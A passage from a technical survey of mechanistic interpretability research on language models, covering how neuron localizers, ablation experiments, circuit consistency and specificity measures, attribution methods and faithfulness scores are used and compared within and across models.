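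Neurons for all four domains were most common in the middle and later layers, and only language neurons appeared in substantial numbers in the early layers. Removing a whole layer would therefore affect several domains at once, so experiments that do this would miss the separation between them.

### What localizers have found

A localizer selects units by their response to inputs rather than their effect on the answer. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the standard brain-imaging contrast to 18 models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords, then selected the units at the output of each layer whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to nonwords. On new material, these units also responded more to sentences than to scrambled words, sums or computer code, as the brain's language network does.

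In ten models, setting just 0.125 per cent of the units to zero, chosen from the selected units, caused a large drop on three language benchmarks, while zeroing as many random units had little effect. With 1 per cent zeroed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". The same method gave much less consistent results for other abilities. A localizer for demanding reasoning found specialised units in three of the ten models, and one for social reasoning found them in four.

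The comparison with random units does not rule out the possibility, raised by Hanna and colleagues, that the localizer simply picks out outlier neurons. If a model had ten such neurons, a random 1 per cent of its units would usually contain none of them, so almost any method that found the outliers would appear far more destructive than random selection. Mistral's output also leaves this possibility open. A model that repeats "fool" has lost its language, but it could hardly do arithmetic in that state either, so the damage may not be specific to language.

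Other findings answer parts of the objection. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that small numbers of the language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did. This result does not depend on ablation, though it shows only a similarity in responses. The syntax units in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* mattered under mean ablation as well as zero ablation. Han and colleagues obtained similar results with counterfactual, mean and zero ablation, but they had chosen their neurons by estimated effect. The agreement among the three methods suggests that zero ablation can be harmless when the selection is sound, but it does not show that a contrast between sentences and nonwords selects the right units.

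Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used localizers to test whether two functional abilities, theory of mind and pragmatics, use the same parts of a model. Theory of mind is working out what other people believe, want or feel, and pragmatics is working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Accuracy on the two was moderately correlated across 48 models (r = 0.68), but that might be because generally better models do better on both.

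To locate theory of mind, they contrasted stories such as these:

- Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. Where will Tom look first?
- A transit agency changes a bus's departure time after printing the schedule. What time does the printed schedule give?

Both stories involve outdated information, but only Tom's requires a reader to consider what someone believes. Another set controlled the wording more tightly by using the same story about a money-sharing game with two questions, one about a player's beliefs and one about how much money the player will have.

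Tsvilodub and colleagues selected up to 1 per cent of the units in 20 models and set them to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units that barely distinguished the two conditions. Zeroing the selected units reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics, with no clear drop on two tests of general language ability. On the scale of their statistical model, the effect on theory of mind was 0.25, only 0.06 more than the control's, and the effect on pragmatics was 0.30, only 0.07 more. Much of the harm may therefore come from setting any units to zero.

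Contrary to one prediction, the damage to pragmatics was not clearly greater than the damage to general language ability, so the evidence that the units are specific to social reasoning is weak. Most of the effect also came from stories about beliefs and the money-sharing game, while stories about irony and deceit, which are closest to pragmatics, did not produce the expected damage.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested other abilities and found that removing the selected units harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. The shared units may therefore track people and objects instead of representing beliefs. To predict where Tom will look for his keys, for example, a model has to keep track of where they were when he left.

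## Whether a located part belongs to its task

The doubt about Tsvilodub and colleagues' theory-of-mind units applies to any located component. If ablating a component lowers a task's score, the model needs that component for the task, but it may also need it for everything else.

Suppose an early MLP block converts every token into a form that later layers can use, so both subject-verb agreement and addition fail without it. Suppose also that one attention head carries the subject's grammatical number and another moves digits. The table gives invented accuracy losses in percentage points.

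| Part removed | Loss on agreement | Loss on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Early MLP block | 75 | 75 |
| Number head | 40 | 2 |
| Digit head | 2 | 40 |
| Agreement circuit (block and number head) | 80 | 75 |
| Addition circuit (block and digit head) | 75 | 80 |

A researcher who tests only agreement would rank the MLP block above the number head, even though the block is not specific to agreement. Specificity is how much more a task's performance drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. For agreement, it is only 80 − 75 = 5 points here. The number head is highly specific, but removing the block does so much damage that comparing whole circuits hardly shows this.

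Consistency is how often the same components recur across examples of one task. If one head carries the subject's grammatical number in "The keys on the cabinet" and a different head does so in "The author near the senators", a circuit averaged over both sentences describes neither well. A component can be consistent without being specific to one task, like the early MLP block, which would appear in the circuit for every sentence and every sum.

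### Measuring consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both properties on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic ("true and (false or true)"), IOI, MIB's multiple-choice colour questions, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC. Its five main models have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

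They scored each model's parts separately for each of 1,000 examples per task, using two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it alters how the gradient passes back through the model. They ran both methods on attention heads and whole MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and on individual MLP neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000).

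In the main results, an example's circuit Cᵢ is the top 10 per cent of units for that example. The task's circuit S contains the units that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. Consistency is then

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If an example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 0.875. To test necessity, Li and Subramani set the task's circuit to zero and compared the damage with that from an equally large random set with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. For specificity they used

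specificity gap = loss from removing the task's own circuit − average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits

| Units and method | Median reuse (%) | Extra loss compared with a random set (% of original accuracy) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6 | 56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4 | 11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9 | 49 | 29.4 |
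| Neurons, RelP | 4.5 | 50 | 26.8 |

Most heads and MLP blocks recurred from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neurons showed the opposite pattern. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, since the gaps for the other three models were between −1.0 and 1.1.

Removing neuron circuits can do a lot of damage despite their low reuse, because they are large. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, and on average about 2,200 of them recur often enough to enter the task's circuit. Li and Subramani conclude that whole components are too coarse to isolate a task's mechanism, while neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

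### Why whole components look unspecific

Some of the low specificity was almost unavoidable. A top-10-per-cent circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 24 components, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. MLP blocks made up 93.5 per cent of the components in EAP-IG's circuits, so any two circuits had to contain mostly the same ones. The logic and IOI circuits were identical. In the Llama and Qwen models, two tasks' circuits shared slightly less than half of their combined components, yet the gaps were only −0.6 to 2.7 points.

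A floor effect may also have hidden some differences. If removing any of the six circuits brings accuracy close to zero, removing a task's own circuit cannot lower accuracy much further than removing another. Smaller circuits reduce this problem. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

They also divided the components in each pair of circuits into those shared by both tasks and those exclusive to one, using only components that appeared in the circuit for every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. But removing those exclusive to addition eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and only 25 per cent on the other tasks. The addition circuit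 thus contained a fairly specific part, like the number head in the invented example.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. From the final position, one of these heads sent 76 per cent of its attention to the beginning-of-text token. Another, in layer 15, sent 34 per cent to the digits in sums, 47 per cent to the truth values in logic problems and 47 per cent to the names in IOI. Zeroing this head would remove all the information it carries, which may differ between tasks. The head could therefore be necessary for both addition and IOI even if the model solves them in different ways.

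The neuron results also have an exception, since removing the neurons that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy unchanged. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which removed sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples also left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each example's own top features instead made the right name more than 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example.

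Low consistency among neurons is weak evidence that a model solves each example differently, because the model could follow one procedure throughout but represent "Mary" and "Alice" with different neurons. Features had an average reuse of 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons in the same model, and were about as specific, but they did not remove the trade-off either.

### Disagreement between attribution methods

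For heads and MLP blocks, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contained no attention heads, while heads made up 39 per cent of the RelP circuit.

EAP-IG tends strongly to select MLP blocks, which makes its circuits resemble one another and differ from RelP circuits. This helps explain both figures. RelP also takes its gradient only at the corrupted input, while EAP-IG uses several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. Both scores are estimates, so if they differ for a particular head, a researcher can settle the question by patching that head.

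### Reconciling this with separate circuits for language and arithmetic

These results seem to conflict with those of Hanna and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues, who found that circuits for language tasks and circuits for arithmetic or other functional tasks mostly could not perform each other's tasks. Han and colleagues also found largely separate neurons for their four domains. The experiments differ in several ways.

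| Study | Units | Main test | Replacement values | Includes grammar or other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | Heads and MLP blocks, or neurons | Remove the circuit | Zero, then averages as a check | No, unless IOI counts |
| Hanna and colleagues; Kisako and colleagues | Mainly edges | Keep the circuit and corrupt the rest | Counterfactual | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | Neurons | Remove the top neurons | Mainly counterfactual | Yes |

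Li and Subramani found neurons to be fairly specific to their tasks, and so did Han and colleagues. The conflict still to be explained is that whole components look unspecific while circuits of edges look separate.

Two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently. Hanna and colleagues showed this for MLP blocks. Every circuit in their study contained every MLP block, but the median overlap in edges between formal and functional tasks was only 0.11. Counting edges instead of components therefore explains much of the difference in overlap. It doesn't explain why the circuits failed on each other's tasks, because the separation became clearer when they built circuits from whole components.

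The difference between sufficiency and necessity could explain that. In the invented example, keeping only the addition circuit would not restore agreement, because the number head is missing, but removing the addition circuit would still destroy agreement, because the MLP block goes with it. The circuits would look separate in the first test and unspecific in the second, and both results would be correct. This is probably the main reason for the conflict over whole components, but it is an inference from separate studies. Applying both tests to the same circuits in the same model would check it directly. The neuron results show that removal does not always hide specificity, so removal probably hides it only when the units are large enough to serve many tasks.

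Zero ablation is a less likely explanation. It removes what agreement and addition have in common, while a counterfactual patch leaves that in place. Using IOI as an example, Miller and colleagues consider zero ablation appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation appropriate if the researcher takes that for granted. But when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages over corrupted inputs instead of zeros, the EAP-IG gap for heads and MLP blocks rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points. The losses for individual pairs of tasks under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

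This makes it unlikely that the result depends on the unnatural value of zero. The replacement could still have affected the result, because they did not patch in activations from a counterfactual version of each example. They also averaged activations position by position, which suits sums with a fixed format better than ARC. The fiftieth token may belong to the question in one ARC prompt and to an answer in another, so the average may not resemble the activation on any real input.

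The choice of tasks probably contributes to the overlap too. Three of the six tasks are multiple-choice questions, whose circuits may share components that handle the format. But the circuits overlapped substantially even for tasks as different as addition and ARC, so task similarity cannot be the whole explanation. None of the six is a standard grammar task, so the study doesn't compare grammar with arithmetic. Its closest evidence is that part of the addition circuit is specific to addition, which fits the findings of Kisako and colleagues. Repeating the experiment with subject–verb agreement would show whether a grammar circuit also has a part specific to its task.

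The scoring may also make general-purpose components look more important than a logit difference would, although this is conjecture. Li and Subramani counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked it first among all tokens. As with MIB's IOI scores, a model could fail this test without confusing the two names.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Low overlap can also mislead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits change when the task stays fixed and only word frequency changes. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten more words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. The researchers used four bands of words, grouped by how often each word appears in the training data, and a mixed condition. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of examples for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

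| Model | Overlap of two circuits from the same band | Overlap of circuits from different bands | Circuit's accuracy on its own condition | Its accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from different bands had reliably less in common than circuits from the same band, but most of the variation also appeared between runs on the same band. The circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. In these four models, moving the final position's activity from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another made the model give the corresponding target at least 94 per cent of the time. The paper calls this combination of different structure and similar function "phantom specialization".

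The paper also reports that edges found for only one band help the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as their own. But the reported gains equal the entire difference in accuracy between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuits. The added edges therefore apparently included many that several bands share, which makes this evidence less clear. The circuits also aren't perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1 per cent on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the smaller size of the common-word circuits.

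A positive control shows that the procedure can detect a real difference between mechanisms, at least in a case built to contain one. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a memorised one, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 between repeated runs on the same rule. Parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

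The main pattern also appeared in subject–verb agreement with an intervening noun. Circuits for subjects in different frequency bands had different edges, but each circuit was only 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate on its own band than on the others. A researcher who compared the circuits for common and rare nouns only by edge overlap could easily mistake this variation for two mechanisms.

Given these findings, an overlap of 0.11 between tasks is better compared with the overlap between repeated runs on a single task, which may be only 0.4, than with 1. The separation between language and arithmetic is also supported by evidence other than overlap. Hanna and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues tested circuits on other tasks, where phantom specialization would have produced high scores. The scores were low, which is good evidence that the circuits differ in function, although a circuit can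 fail another task because it lacks one essential connection.

The paper describes a related study in which Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined every candidate explanation of small networks trained on true-or-false functions. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. Larger networks had far more valid explanations. In another study, they found that gradient-based attribution scores varied widely across inputs. A single run can therefore produce a circuit that works without showing that it is the only one.

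### Faithfulness depends on the settings

Even with a fixed circuit, the score depends on how the researcher measures it. Wang and colleagues got 87 per cent for their IOI circuit by mean-ablating whole components and treating token positions separately. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit, ablating edges instead of components raised the score substantially, while resample ablation and ablating at every token position lowered it. Ablating edges at particular positions, the setting closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100 per cent.

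The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 per cent and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first, the IOI circuit scored substantially higher.

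The units used for evaluation can have an even larger effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests the edges common to all five conditions in two ways. One keeps only those edges, and the other keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one of them. Keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 in Pythia 1.4B. A researcher who selects edges but tests whole components may therefore credit the circuit with accuracy that depends on other connections.

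### Circuit stability as a sign of generalization

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats variation in the parts used for different inputs as information about the model. If a model has a general method of adding, it should use much the same parts for short and long numbers. A model that uses a different method for each length will eventually fail at some length.

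Sun avoids choosing a cut-off for which edges to include. Every edge keeps a score, its average effect when ablated, and the full set of scores is a "soft circuit". To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by score in each and calculates Spearman's correlation ρ between the rankings. A model is stable at level ε if

minimum over ways of dividing the task of [average ρ between two subtasks] > ε

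The average weights each subtask by how often it occurs. Splitting addition problems by number of digits tests a different kind of generalization than splitting them by whether they need a carry. Taking the minimum requires the model to be stable under every split the researcher considers.

Sun applied this to Gemma 2 2B with numbers of one to eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families, including sums with equally long numbers, sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one group, which suggests that they share some important edges.

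Order does not matter in addition, so a model with a general method should add an eight-digit number and a two-digit number the same way whichever comes first. Gemma's edge rankings put the two orders in different families. Gemma was also more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun interprets this match between circuits and accuracy as a sign that unstable circuits may cause failures to generalize. The paper also reports that circuit stability predicts generalization in logic and sports questions, and that asking a model to reason step by step can increase stability.

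The addition results are correlational. Digits also appear at different positions in sums of different lengths, which could change both the edge scores and the difficulty. The word-frequency experiment shows that a different ranking does not necessarily mean a different method. Running each family's circuit on the other families' sums would give stronger evidence. Repeated runs on one subtask would show how much the rankings vary by chance.

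Li and Subramani's training results also complicate the link between consistency and ability, because they show that consistency can be high in a model that cannot yet do the task. They measured how much of each example's circuit recurred in at least 95 per cent of examples as OLMo-2 1B was trained. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent, when the model was still near chance on most of the tasks. On the colour questions, it rose to between 30 and 33 per cent during a later stage that sharply improved the model's accuracy on them. These results don't contradict Sun's, which compare subtasks instead of examples and use edge rankings instead of sets of components.

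### Controls for a careful study

For a claim that certain components belong to subject–verb agreement, the following controls cover the main alternatives:

1. Remove random sets of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, to estimate how much damage any removal would cause.
2. Find the circuit again with fresh sentences, including rare nouns. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most runs select. The overlap between runs is the baseline for comparisons with other tasks.
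3. Test every circuit on every task, both by keeping it and by removing it. The other tasks should include a related one, such as pronoun gender, and an unrelated one with an equally short answer, such as naming a capital.
4. Use circuits small enough that removing them leaves some accuracy. Then remove the shared and exclusive components separately, so that one general-purpose MLP block cannot hide a specific head.
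5. Repeat the main comparison with a second attribution method and with counterfactual ablation, and patch the components on which the methods disagree.
6. Evaluate selected edges as edges, and report the scores of individual sentences along with the average and how it was calculated.
7. Run the whole procedure on two tasks that are known to use different components. If it finds no difference there, its failure to find one between agreement and another task means little.

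## Comparing results from one model to another

A researcher who has located subject–verb agreement in one model will usually want to know whether other models handle it the same way. They can't use edge overlap to find out, because head 5 of layer 9 in Llama-3.1 8B, for example, has no built-in counterpart in Qwen3-8B. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two heads along with all their weights would change their numbers but not the model's answers. Models also differ in how many layers and heads they have. Smaller units have the same problem. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which compares models trained on computer code, points out that each model has its own set of sparse autoencoder features, with no built-in correspondence between the sets.

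### What researchers can compare instead

Five measures avoid matching individual components, and each relies on an assumption.

| Measure | What the researcher compares | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | The layer of an important component, divided by the number of layers | Models reach the same stage of processing at the same fraction of their depth |
| Circuit size | The smallest circuit that reaches a fixed faithfulness | An edge does a similar amount of work in each model |
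| Role of a head | Whether each model has heads that do a certain job, such as name movers | The test for the role finds heads that really do the job |
| Causal variable | Interchange intervention accuracy for the same variable, such as the carry | The method is equally good at finding the variable in each model |
| Transfer pattern | Which tasks' circuits can perform which other tasks | Each task tests the same ability in each model |

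*Single-Position Intervention Fails*, which studies how models infer a task from examples in the prompt, gives some support for comparing models by relative depth. In four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, interventions worked best at about 30 per cent of the depth. In Llama-3.2-3B this was layer 8 of 28, where patching all the example answers at once transferred the task up to 96 per cent of the time. *What, Where, and How* provides a counterexample in code models, where the Qwen model handles programming concepts mainly in layers 17 to 19 and the DeepSeek model in layers 6 and 7. This difference exists even though largely the same concepts have circuits in both models.

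The relative size of circuits in different models depends on whether the researcher measures the number of edges or their share of the model's total. A circuit with 200 of a small model's 20,000 edges contains 1 per cent of them, while one with 1,000 of a larger model's 200,000 edges contains 0.5 per cent. The second circuit has five times as many edges as the first but makes up half as large a share of its model.

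Finding a causal variable in two models is more informative than failing to find one in a single model. Mueller and colleagues found the position of the correct option in both Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, so both models probably represent it. Gemma's low scores for the carry are weaker evidence that it doesn't represent the carry, because the methods may have missed it.

### Transfer patterns in two invented models

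The last measure does not require matching components across models. Suppose a researcher finds circuits for agreement, pronoun gender and addition in two models and tests every circuit on every task. The table gives invented faithfulness scores.

| Circuit | Model A: agreement | Model A: pronouns | Model A: addition | Model B: agreement | Model B: pronouns | Model B: addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
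| Agreement | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pronouns | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Addition | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Within a model, two circuits are similar if they do well and badly on the same tasks. The distance between the agreement and pronoun circuits in model A is

√(0.6² + 0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.79

The agreement circuit is 1.33 from the addition circuit, so agreement and pronouns form a group and addition is separate. In model B, the agreement circuit is 1.24 from the pronoun circuit but only 0.72 from the addition circuit, so agreement and addition form the group instead.

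The adjusted Rand index measures how well two such groupings agree. It counts the pairs of tasks that are in the same group in both models, then corrects for the number expected by chance:

ARI = (pairs together in both − expected) / (maximum − expected)

If model A puts p pairs together and model B puts q pairs together, out of N pairs, the number expected to be together in both by chance is pq/N, and the maximum is (p + q)/2. In the example, p and q are both 1, N is 3, and no pair is together in both models, so the index is (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5. An index of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

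### Do real models group tasks alike?

Kisako and colleagues applied this index to their ten language and arithmetic tasks. Their five models make ten pairs, and they divided each model's tasks into two to six groups.

| Number of groups | Mean index | Median | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
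| 5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

With only ten tasks, moving one of them changes the index a lot. If one model splits the tasks five and five, and moving one task gives another model's split of six and four, the index is 0.60. This is also the median when tasks are split into two groups, so a typical pair of models may disagree about roughly one task. The lowest value, 0.29, requires a larger disagreement.

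The averages also don't show which models disagree. Kisako and colleagues also compared the models without choosing a number of groups. The clustering procedure merges the most similar tasks first, so each pair of tasks has a distance at which the two join the same group. The correlation of these distances between models was 0.95 to 0.98 among Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, but only 0.45 to 0.59 between Llama-3.1 8B and each other model. Llama is in four of the ten pairs of models, so one unusual model can account for much of the wide range.

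The separate transfer scores suggest a reason, which is that language tasks seem to share more circuitry in Llama than in the other four models. Llama's pronoun circuit preserved 0.94 of the agreement score and its word-category circuit preserved 0.56, compared with 0.09 to 0.41 and −0.07 to 0.07 in the other models. Llama's agreement circuit scored 1.60 on its own task, which inflates the comparison, but dividing by 1.60 still leaves 0.59 and 0.35. Kisako and colleagues found no simple link with model family or size, and the two larger Qwen models had patterns closer to Gemma's than to the smallest Qwen model's.

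### MIB's two circuit scores

Mueller and colleagues also report results for several models, but they designed their scores to compare localization methods. Each method ranks a model's edges, and the researcher uses the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher values are better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so the best value is 0.

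A short calculation with four sizes shows how the two can favour different methods.

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness, method 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 0.26 |

For method 2, the area under the curve is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.06. The distance from 1 averages 0.5 over the first stretch and 0.2 over the other two, which gives 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.26. Method 2 has the better CPR because its middle circuit outperforms the full model, probably by leaving out harmful edges. Method 1's circuits behave more like the full model, so it has the better CMD.

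The table below gives EAP-IG's scores from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB. Each cell contains CMD, then CPR. Most empty cells are for combinations of model and task where the model's accuracy was below 75 per cent, which the competition left out, or where the model splits numbers into digits.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
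|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.04 / 3.20 | 0.01 / 2.08 |
| Arithmetic | – | – | – | 0.00 / 0.99 |
| Multiple choice (colours) | – | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.06 / 1.64 | 0.14 / 1.05 |
| ARC, easy | – | – | 0.04 / 1.53 | 0.11 / 1.04 |
| ARC, challenge | – | – | – | 0.22 / 0.98 |

Gemma's two IOI scores could not come from the same circuits, since an average faithfulness of 3.20 is far from 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that researchers rank edges by absolute score for CMD. This keeps harmful edges in the circuit, while ranking by signed score adds them last.

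Random circuits score 0.68 to 0.75 on CMD and 0.25 to 0.32 on CPR, mostly because of how the scores are calculated. Even if a circuit with half the edges preserves nothing, the straight line from there to the full model has an area of 0.25 under it. Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits. A method whose circuits were useless up to 5 per cent of the edges and perfect from 10 per cent upwards would have a CMD of only 0.075. A low CMD therefore does not guarantee that the method finds a small circuit that works.

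### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight circuit methods in the competition. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores of several existing methods, which gave a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training examples and discarded edges whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

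A method's performance depended heavily on the model. Brunello and colleagues' method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where random circuits scored 0.72. Nikankin and colleagues' method matched or slightly beat EAP-IG on IOI, but on multiple choice in Llama its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Its CPR on that task was higher, at 1.22 compared with 1.05. In the competition's other track, one team improved on MIB's scores for causal variables by allowing non-linear representations, so some earlier failures to find a variable may have been due to the methods.

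Edin and colleagues later reported a new best result on MIB's circuit tests by correcting for a kind of redundancy inside attention heads. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information, reducing attention to one only shifts it to the other, so the head's output stays the same. Gradients then make both tokens look unimportant. If one model contains more of this redundancy than another, the same gradient-based method will miss more of its circuit.

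None of these scores shows that two models share a mechanism. EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.04 or less on IOI in all four models, so the edges it finds reproduce each model's behaviour, but they could carry out a different procedure in each one.

### The same roles across training and scale

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues compared procedures directly. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI, pronoun gender, year comparison and subject–verb agreement in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model has 154 saved copies from its training on 300 billion tokens. For each copy, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of performance.

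The components appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the time they learned indirect object identification (IOI). The heads in each role then changed. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Late in training, one head gradually stopped predicting the next item in a sequence, while another took over. The model's performance remained stable throughout.

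To test whether the procedure also remained stable, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the IOI circuit contributed. For example, they corrupted the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, then divided the resulting drop in logit difference by the drop from corrupting everything that earlier heads send to the name movers. If the two drops are 1.5 and 2.0, the S-inhibition heads account for 75 per cent of that step. These shares were generally above 50 per cent in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and showed no dramatic shifts when heads changed roles. They were above 70 per cent for the heads that determine the final answer.

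Pythia 160M had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger models did. Heads that lower the probability of repeated names hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they lowered the probability of the wrong name. The number of heads and MLP blocks in a circuit also correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Larger models have more components overall, so their circuits don't necessarily take up a larger share of the model.

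This is good evidence that a role can persist when a different head takes it over, but Pythia is a favourable case because all its models share an architecture and training data. That may be why they acquired the same components at the same time. Random starting values seem to matter less. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly similar points in copies of Pythia 14M that differed only in their random seed.

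### Comparing numbers in different families

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to three model families. Their prompts have the form "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", and the counterfactual swaps the two numbers. All six models chose correctly between "Yes" and "No" at least 98 per cent of the time. Each effect in the table is the share of the score gap that patching a single head restored.

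| Model | Strongest head's layer | Relative depth | Its effect | Next head's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B Instruct | 25 of 42 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

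Relative depth alone would place Gemma with the Qwen models. Bhardia and colleagues then looked at the residual stream entering each layer, reduced to the two directions along which it varied most. In the Qwen models, "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed before the strongest head's layer and clearly separate after it. In Llama, they were already separate at layer 13, and in Gemma they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localized circuit, while Llama and Gemma compute the answer earlier and across more components.

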